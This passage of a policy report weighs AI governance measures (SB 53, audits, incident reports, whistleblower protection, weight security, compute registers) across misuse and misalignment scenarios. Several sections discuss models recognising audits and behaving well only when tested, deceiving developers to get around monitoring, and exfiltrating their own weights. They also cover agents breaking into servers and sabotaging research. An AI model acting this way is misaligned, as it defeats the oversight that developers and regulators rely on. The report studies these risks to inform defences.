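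For each proposal, the CSET researchers asked why its authors wanted to govern AI, what they wanted to govern, who would do it and how. The researchers then identified the proposal's assumptions, meaning what would have to be true for it to succeed. For example, a bill that requires developers to hire outside auditors can succeed only if competent auditors exist and can get access to the models. The researchers counted an assumption as shared if at least two proposals depended on it.

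The proposals overlap mostly in the people and procedures they rely on. All five depend on risk-management standards, company disclosures, and information sharing among developers, users and government. Four assume that government has enough technical talent, that outside auditors can do the audits, and that developers can put general guidance into practice.

There was much less agreement on which techniques reduce risk. Four proposals rely on identifying risks from frontier models before the models cause harm. But only two or three, not always the same ones, rely on each of four other techniques: preventing model theft, marking AI-generated content, tracing harm back to an AI system, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power.

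Procedures are probably easier to agree on than specific techniques because they require fewer shared assumptions about the danger. A consumer group and a biosecurity expert can both want companies to report incidents, even if they expect very different ones. Monitoring computing power, by contrast, makes sense only to someone who believes the danger comes from very large models.

| Measure | Asterisk essay | Knight First Amendment Institute essay | Proposals in the CSET study that rely on it |
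|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose how they develop AI or keep it safe | Supports | No-regret | 5 of 5 |
| Government has technical expertise | Supports | No-regret | 4 of 5 |
| Outside auditors examine AI systems | Supports | Not in the four groups | 4 of 5 |
| Companies report incidents | Supports | No-regret | 3 of 5 |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Supports | No-regret | At least 2 of 5 |
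| Defenders use AI | Supports | Partly no-regret, partly disputed | Not a shared assumption |
| No AI system controls critical systems by itself | Supports | Not in the four groups | Not a shared assumption |

Four of the five proposals depend on competent auditors, so a shortage would threaten all four. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found auditors lacked independence and worked to poorly defined standards, and they note that few organisations have adopted a common format for incident reports. Governments that spent money on training auditors and hiring technical staff would help whichever of these proposals became law.

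The sample is small and entirely American, and the researchers don't present it as representative. They also left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely specified the order in which things should happen.

### What larger groups of experts think

Six authors and five documents are too few to show how widely experts agree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters that resemble the two worldviews, with experts in one seeing AI as a controllable tool and those in the other seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. Of all the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the concern probably extends well into the first cluster. However, experts who share this concern don't necessarily support any particular law.

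Practitioners may not see misuse and misalignment as competing worries. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) presents a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran from April 30 to July 15, 2026. The respondents included retired generals and former senior White House officials. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. Over half thought the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI was at or above the level they found acceptable, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

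*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on whether each of 27 measures would reduce four large-scale risks from AI. Many favoured incident reports across different kinds of risk, comparing them to the reports that make flying safer, and several wanted companies to include near misses. They also saw promise in independent audits before release, though some warned that audits alone might not be enough against complex or long-term risks. This is evidence that the same measures appeal to people thinking about different dangers, which is close to what a robust policy needs.

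Even a popular economic policy can depend on the scenario. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which helped run the survey, the respondents were 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported both retraining and the broader programmes.

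Economists and the public therefore both support retraining. But in the rapid scenario, AI outperforms both clerical workers and paralegals, so a clerk who retrains as a paralegal has moved from one automated occupation to another. A basic income, on which the two groups disagree, might help more in that case. A government can expect little resistance to a measure that both groups support, but it still has to check how the measure would work in each scenario.

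Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run economic effects mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of disagreements about policy, better forecasts of AI capabilities alone won't resolve them.

### When the forecasts changed

When the joint essay appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. For some time afterwards, events seemed to support longer timelines. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5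 2026 Timelines Update*.

Their November 10 update was much larger. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

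Kokotajlo previously had the earliest forecast for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, giving it an even chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters in the update now expect it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI is close to what the joint essay called strong AGI, so the two sides may no longer share the essay's forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

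Narayanan and Kapoor's side has reasons not to follow. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI system could be a superb AI researcher and still need data from hospitals, factories or courts before it surpassed experts there. The report therefore gives people who already expected such bottlenecks no reason to change their minds. As a result, the two sides disagree more about timing now than when they wrote together.

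Most of the shared policies do not depend on the forecast. The case for alignment research is that nobody has solved alignment, whether strong AGI is one year away or thirty. The case for watching for secret progress has become stronger. METR's report was the main reason for the November revision, and Lifland and colleagues also used Anthropic's published graph of how far AI was automating the company's research. Without such information, outsiders would have learned of the acceleration later, if at all. Kapoor and colleagues also want to measure progress towards self-improving AI, although they expect different results.

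Government expertise and independent audits are worth having under both forecasts, but they take years to build. If an official hires the first technical staff in 2027, that may be too late under one of the forecasts.

The ban on AI control of critical systems also depends on the forecast, though less obviously. According to the joint essay, it would not be surprising if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. As long as AI is that unreliable, keeping it away from a power grid gives up almost no benefit. If it becomes reliable much sooner, the ban will give up large benefits, and companies and armies will ask for exceptions.

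The point of agreement most open to challenge is that spreading AI through the economy is generally good. This view fits best with the premise that AI remains a tool until strong AGI arrives. Lifland and colleagues now think that companies are about to build systems they are not on track to align. If they are right, businesses that adopt each new model quickly could soon be letting AI that nobody can trust use their computers.

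Unlike the joint essay, the update also calls for developers to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues, writing the same day, put resilience first instead. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they oppose protecting the status quo for its own sake and expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

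Stix and Maas warned that incompletely theorized agreements could be brittle in this way. People who set aside their reasons for supporting a measure may not know where their agreement ends until events expose the limit. Here, both sides can still support the same transparency law, but one now thinks it does far too little.

### From headings to laws

Stix and Maas also worried that people might agree only on a principle, such as responsible development, and not on a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They called this the worst of both worlds, because the apparent agreement discourages debate without producing any action. This can happen with one of their own examples, the suggestion that both of their groups could support more caution about publishing AI research that others might misuse. Hardly anyone opposes caution, but agreeing on it doesn't settle whether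 a company should publish a model's weights.

The joint essay is more specific than that, but it omits most of what a legislator would have to write. For example, it calls for regular independent audits without specifying what happens when a model fails one. Someone who fears a takeoff would want a regulator to stop the model's release, while someone who fears concentrated power might prefer to publish the result and let customers and defenders respond. A law that required audits but attached no consequences could satisfy both, but might change very little.

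"Control" of a critical system is also hard to define. An AI system that launches missiles clearly controls them. It is less clear whether an agent controls a data centre if it schedules the computing jobs there and an engineer can override it but rarely checks. The two sides would also have to decide whether the ban should ever end and what evidence would justify ending it.

People who fear the same thing can propose different laws. The 24 scholars and the sponsors of SB-1047 both wanted to prevent catastrophes from frontier models, but the scholars proposed licences, which the bill did not include. Narayanan and colleagues warn policymakers not to group people together merely because they share a view of the risk.

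SB-1047 also shows that popular measures can meet opposition when a bill combines them with contested ones. The bill required audits and incident reports and protected whistleblowers. But it also required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that opposition to the bill united companies protecting their interests with scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority, using a justification that convinced only people who already shared the bill's premises.

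California later passed a less comprehensive law, SB 53. One pair of bills is weak evidence, and the politics may have changed between the two. Still, it suggests that legislators who want to pass the measures both groups support should put them in their own bill, and argue for shutdown requirements and release bans separately.

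## What do transparency, audits and incident reports achieve in each scenario?

California's SB 53 consists almost entirely of measures that both sides support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Experts he had convened then published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which stressed transparency and reporting. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, rewrote SB 53 around those ideas, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

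SB 53 provides information. It doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model or protect a hospital from hackers, so how much harm it prevents depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

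Help with a weapon is misuse and evading control is usually misalignment, but an unsupervised cyberattack could be either. The definition can therefore be used before anyone knows the cause, as in RAND's exercise about the attack on Los Angeles. A developer has to consider the risk of such an attack whether a criminal or the model might start it.

The definition handles misuse by powerful people less well. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it exempts the lawful activity of the federal government. If officials used AI against citizens under an order that the courts upheld, SB 53 would not count that as a catastrophic risk. The definition also exempts information that a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably approve of this second exemption, since they doubt that AI adds much to what a would-be bioterrorist can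 already find online.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, also covers both dangers. Its safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act bind companies either way, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine them. Signatories send a safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but publish summaries only where that helps to reduce the risk, so Europe relies more on a regulator and less on public readers than California does.

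### Published safety policies

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model before offering it to others (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). The readers of these documents include customers, rival companies, researchers and, potentially, attackers.

Disclosing a safety failure can help address misuse even after the failure has been fixed. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company revealed in a risk report that these filters had not covered its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The disclosure came about four months after the gap closed, too late to protect anyone while the filters were off. But it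 let other companies check their own filters for the same gap, and it let officials ask whether anyone had exploited it.

Publishing earlier might have done harm by showing a malicious contractor where to ask. Transparency about safeguards fails when attackers can act on it faster than defenders can. SB 53 therefore lets developers leave out details to protect public safety or cybersecurity, but they must describe what they removed and why. A regulator can learn of a gap immediately and the public after it is fixed, but only if the company reports it to the regulator.

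In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can do little to check that estimate. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, a company may report good results on alignment tests, but readers can't tell whether the training produced a safer model or one that had only learned to pass the tests. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence.

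Rival AI companies would get part of the practical benefit of transparency. Cotra finds that researchers at AI companies already read each other's published reports for ideas on alignment and monitoring, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. These reports rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method. Scientists outside the industry would also benefit. They have less reason to favour speed, since a catastrophe would harm them and they would profit little from faster progress.

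A company can also change its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Calvin adds that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties when a company breaks its published policy, which may encourage companies to promise less.

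The gap over internal use matters most in a takeoff, when policies that concentrate on release, such as government testing before release, would come too late. SB 53 partly addresses this. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials who read an alarming summary could warn others, but the law gives them no power to take the model out of use.

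If progress is slow, published policies have little downside and do modest good. They help customers compare suppliers and give regulators time to learn what a useful report looks like. But a framework for catastrophic risks barely covers an unreliable medical tool or a wave of minor frauds, which would be among the more likely harms.

### Independent audits

SB 53 doesn't require audits. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The European code does ask signatories to use independent evaluators, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the signatories can't find qualified ones.

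An audit for misuse can test a model's safeguards fairly directly. If auditors get the model to help design a pathogen, the safeguards don't work. If the auditors can't, a more skilled attacker might still succeed, but there is no reason to expect the model to behave better for the auditors than for a criminal.

A misaligned model might have such a reason. How much a passed audit should reassure anyone depends on how likely a misaligned model is to pass it:

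odds of misalignment after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass | misaligned) / *P*(pass | aligned).

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model would always pass an audit. If a misaligned model would pass one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 2%. If it would pass nine times in ten, the probability falls only to 18%. If it would always recognise the audit and behave well until the end, a pass leaves the probability at 20% and should not reassure the official. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

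Most of the evidence on how audits perform comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about the risks of automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR published its original review together with an updated one, which anticipated changes to the public version of the report. METR may therefore have helped improve the report, though that wouldn't necessarily make the model safer.

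In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

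If progress slows, an audit's finding that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe could hold for years, because the model's successors may also be too weak. In a takeoff, the finding could be out of date within months. Auditors would have to repeat their work as capabilities grew, and a company would need to give them access before it used each new model.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for two assessments that it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D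 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) produced the estimate that led the *AI 2027* forecasters to shorten their timelines. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the finding alongside Amodei's own calls to slow down. The audit gave the public a reason to ask why the company's pace differed from its advice.

However, the public could not check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. The redactions complicate Cotra's proposal, because outsiders need the evidence to judge the auditor, but some of it could help a rival build dangerous AI sooner. This resembles the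 fourth scenario in the worked example. A regulator could reduce this conflict by reviewing the full evidence without publishing it.

Audits can also cover several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. Participation was voluntary, and no Chinese company took part.

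### Promises to hire auditors

Two recent agreements would make audits more common. One is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards, and says the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Basu read the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

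The accord had no dates until December, when the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They must have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore be hired up to a month before the standards they might check are in place. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that hired an auditor this December and received the first report in 2028 would have kept its promise. That might be acceptable if AI progress is slow, but it would be too late in the futures that *AI 2027* forecasts.

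The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, adopted on November 9, addresses misuse and misalignment more explicitly. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls for common ways to evaluate models both for dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks, and for risks from misalignment, including loss of control. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to their judgement.

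Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, among them Britain, France, Anthropic and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and Moonshot are not on the list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks enforcement power. It could still be useful if the signatories keep their promise to publish evaluation results in a standard format, because even people in countries that didn't sign could then compare models.

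### Incident reports

An incident report describes something that has already happened, so people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on its contents. According to BillTrack50's summary, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also submit reports.

Suppose criminals use AI to break into a water company through a flaw in old software. A prompt report helps other operators with the same flaw only if they can fix it before the attackers reach them.

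With misalignment, the value of incident reports comes more from comparing many of them. In the Take-Off scenario, each incident looks isolated and each repair appears to work. An office that received reports from every company might notice that different models were hiding mistakes in similar ways, which no single company could see. If progress is slow, the collected reports would gradually give forecasters a record they now lack of how often and how badly AI systems fail.

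California will miss many of the early signs because of how it defines an incident. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. Under the final text, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test for such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state may therefore learn about a deceptive model sooner than a stolen one. The European code calls for a report on a serious security breach, including stolen weights, within five days. Several experts in the 2024 survey of 76 wanted companies to report near misses, but these mostly fall outside California's definition.

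Reports can also mislead when the company that had the incident decides what caused it. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticized a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its model Claude had hacked outsiders because of a misconfiguration, and that the cases were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The cause affects what legislators do next, since a misconfiguration calls for better test procedures and a misaligned model calls for changes to training or a halt. If the reporting form requested the system's logs before an explanation, the cause would remain open for someone else to examine.

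METR showed how such an examination could work when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to Cotra, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can.

There is some evidence that incidents change behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, and Cotra says that the incidents, together with faster progress, persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that development should slow down. But the two companies already knew about their own incidents, so their response can't be attributed to a reporting law. Such a law would matter more for companies that had not yet had an incident, and for officials who would otherwise not learn about incidents at all.

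Incident reporting fails when no responsible developer is monitoring how a model is used. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines has no reason to report what the model does, and the original developer cannot see it. In the Open Frontier scenario, where such models are common, reports would have to come mainly from victims, who may not realise that AI was involved.

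### Whistleblower protection

Employees often know about a danger before outsiders do. Before the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, engineers had switched off its emergency brake, and an employee with a safe way to object might have prevented the death. Incentives inside a company can be dangerous in any scenario, so protecting employees who speak up is one of the more robust measures.

Whistleblower protection is also one of the few transparency measures that could expose misuse by a company's own leaders. An executive who secretly trained a model to be personally loyal would be unlikely to describe this in a safety framework or show it to an auditor, but an engineer on the project could report it. In a misalignment scenario, an employee could reveal that managers had ignored signs of deception by a model or skipped a promised test.

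SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, according to DWT (2025). Its specific protections apply to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden loyalty may have to rely on more general employment law. The Paris Call is broader. Its governments promise confidential channels for employees and "other relevant stakeholders", but they still have to create these channels.

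Whistleblowing requires a human witness. If a misaligned model deceives everyone at the company, nobody has anything to report. The number of potential witnesses also falls as AI takes over research. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have a similar worry about coups, which is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to support one. Whistleblower protections for employees could therefore be most valuable before a takeoff and lose much of their value during one.

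### Which developers the thresholds leave out

California and the EU both apply their rules to only some AI developers, and each threshold reflects a guess about where the danger will come from.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations used in training | SB 53's definition of a frontier model | The danger comes from the largest models | A smaller model that matches an older frontier model |
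| More than 10²⁵ operations used in training | The EU's presumption that a model poses systemic risk | The same, at a tenth of the size | Small specialised models, unless the Commission adds them |
| More than $500 million in annual revenue | SB 53's fuller duties | The danger comes from established companies | A laboratory with rich investors and few customers |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | The harm comes in one large event | Thousands of small frauds |

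The computing thresholds suit a takeoff, in which the most dangerous system is likely to be among the largest, but they suit Open Frontier poorly. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 0.5 × 10²⁶ in two years. SB 53 would no longer cover it, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

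A laboratory that spent its investors' money on reaching superintelligence and sold nothing along the way could have the most dangerous system in the world and no revenue, so revenue is a poor guide to risk in that scenario. SB 53 would still require the laboratory to report critical incidents, but not to publish a full safety framework. SB 1047 would have covered it, because that bill used a threshold of $100 million in training costs instead. But a revenue threshold spares small companies from paperwork, which matters to people who expect slow progress and fear concentrated markets.

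Lower thresholds would cover more of the dangerous models but would also produce more reports than a small office could read. A legislature that doesn't want to rely on one scenario could apply cheap duties, such as incident reporting, to many developers and expensive ones, such as audits, to a few.

### Does information reduce harm by itself?

In decision theory, information is valuable if it might lead someone to choose differently. In the worked example with three scenarios, a government that gave a takeoff a probability of 20% would spread access to AI, with an expected value of 3.2 points. Suppose an audit has a one-in-four chance of an alarming result, which would raise the probability to 50%, and any other result would lower it to 10%. If the government can restrict access after an alarm, its expected value before the audit rises to about 4.1. If it has no legal power to change course,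 the expected value stays at 3.2 and the audit is worth nothing. The audit is also worth nothing if it can only move the probability to 15% or 25%, because spreading access is the best choice at both.

Organizations outside government can also act on what a government learns. A hospital can repair its software, a bank can warn its customers, and a rival developer can fix the same gap in its filters, all without a new law. Companies may also take more care if they know they must publish their mistakes, though there is little evidence for this. Information alone can therefore reduce harm from misuse, because many of the people who receive it can protect themselves. It can also reduce harm under slow progress, because customers and courts have time to respond. But a report that a model has deceived its developer protects almost nobody until the developer or a government stops using the model,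 and SB 53 gives no official the power to order that.

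## Do security, compute oversight and public defences help in every scenario?

Some measures can prevent harm without anyone having to read a report and act on it. A developer can make its models harder to steal, a government can keep track of the computers that run them, and hospitals, power companies and suppliers of synthetic DNA can make attacks harder to carry out. These measures look robust because they target steps that a criminal and a misaligned AI system may both have to take, such as copying a file or breaking into a network.

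### Guarding the weights

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, data and expertise, but anyone who copies the finished weights can skip all of that. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a report that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both figures are old, but running a model is still far cheaper than training one.

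Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They take up terabytes, so a thief needs time to copy them, and most employees can do their jobs without reading the whole file. RAND's scale for weight security has five levels. A company at Security Level 1 can fend off amateurs, and a company at Level 3 can disrupt criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

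A non-profit task force has drafted a standard for the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The developer would keep the weights in an enclave, inside a network with no outside connection, and run only approved software there. It would also physically limit how much data could leave the enclave per second, so that nobody could get the weights out even if every other measure failed.

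Limiting how fast data can leave the enclave slows the copying of a model's weights, whether a spy is copying them or the model is copying itself. A two-terabyte model could be copied in under five hours over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second, but it would take nearly eight months at 100 kilobytes per second. Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and say that the defences against it "substantially overlap" with those against states, although their draft doesn't yet include any measures specific to misaligned models.

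The overlap is only partial because a spy starts outside the barriers, while the model starts inside them. In the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of that company's servers, penetrated OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Defences designed only to keep outsiders out would miss the attack on OpenAI's systems. When *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank security projects, studying how AI systems might attack the computers that host them came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, so they could profit if others took the advice. A misaligned model could also do damage without escaping,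 for example by sabotaging the research it was supposed to help with.

Thieves can avoid the enclave as well. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale (International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026)). A company can do this without access to the weights, by collecting a model's answers and training its own model on them. It can also learn how its rival trained the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal such know-how, and some of the know-how is simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation.

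### What strong security costs

To protect know-how from the most capable states, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. It would also have to divide information among its staff so that few people knew any complete secret. These rules make a model harder to steal, but they also make it harder for employees to notice that managers are hiding something. An engineer who sees only one part of a training run is less likely to discover that someone has given the model a secret loyalty.

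The highest levels of security would also draw companies and governments closer together. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough and suggest that companies may need the state's help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects them to seek support from intelligence agencies. Someone who fears that a few people will use AI to seize power would see a small, vetted group working in secret with the security services as part of the danger. Weak security wouldn't solve this problem, because a stolen model would usually go to a hostile state or a criminal gang, and the theft wouldn't make the model's owners answerable to the public. Outside auditors who can enter the enclave would do more to hold the owners accountable, provided the government doesn't choose all the auditors.

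Whether weight security is robust therefore depends on how much of it a company adopts. Basic measures, such as storing weights only in data centres and limiting who can read them, cost little and help against both thieves and misaligned models. They would make sense even for a company that only wanted to protect its investment. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly Level 3, and notes that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach a restricted Anthropic model. Sella Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Level 3 may offer less protection than it used to, since weaker attackers can now use AI.

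The value of Level 5 security depends more on how AI develops. It could be worth almost any price to protect a model that can automate AI research, which is the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. If progress is slow and open-weight models stay a few months behind, a company would be spending heavily to protect something that others will soon publish. Once a developer releases a model's weights, RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies.

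Thiergart and colleagues try to avoid making this choice too early. They want companies to start now on the parts that take years, such as buildings and special chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to. It would pay for construction in every scenario but accept the secrecy only if it became necessary. Six months is still a long time in *AI 2027*, where AI goes from surpassing human coders to surpassing humans at everything in less than a year.

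### Knowing where the computers are

If a dangerous model escaped, someone would have to find the computers it was running on. One proposal is to keep large amounts of computing power only in known places. If officials suspected that an AI system was out of control, they would send inspectors with a paper list to each site. The inspectors would plug a screen and keyboard directly into the machines to see what they were doing, since the AI might have falsified anything sent over a network. If that failed, they would cut the power.

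Supporters of the idea argue that it would have almost no drawbacks, because most AI already runs in large data centres and developers could carry on much as before. A robot might react slightly more slowly if its computing took place in a nearby building.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes how a government might begin overseeing compute. American companies would have to notify the government of large data centres, frontier training runs and large jobs that foreign customers run on American-owned clouds. Auditors could receive detailed but anonymised reports from the biggest data centres, and regulators might eventually inspect the centres. The authorities would halt training runs that broke the rules.

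How long such a register stays useful depends on the danger. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The best model needs an enormous cluster, and next year's will probably need a larger one, so a regulator worried about the frontier can keep watching the few largest sites. But the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

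Like SB 53's computing threshold, a fixed threshold for the register would soon be outdated. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate, a $100 million model would cost $1 million to reproduce after four years. Toner compares trying to keep watch over such models to monitoring nuclear weapons in a world where bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone who had one.

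A terrorist who wants help with a weapon doesn't need to train a model and can run an existing one on local hardware, without sending the request to a data centre. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that this kind of misuse can no longer be detected through the cloud, because capable models now run locally. Compute oversight is therefore much more useful in a takeoff than against widespread misuse. Even in a takeoff, it would help only if other countries kept similar registers, since an escaped model could rent machines abroad.

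### Who may cut the power?

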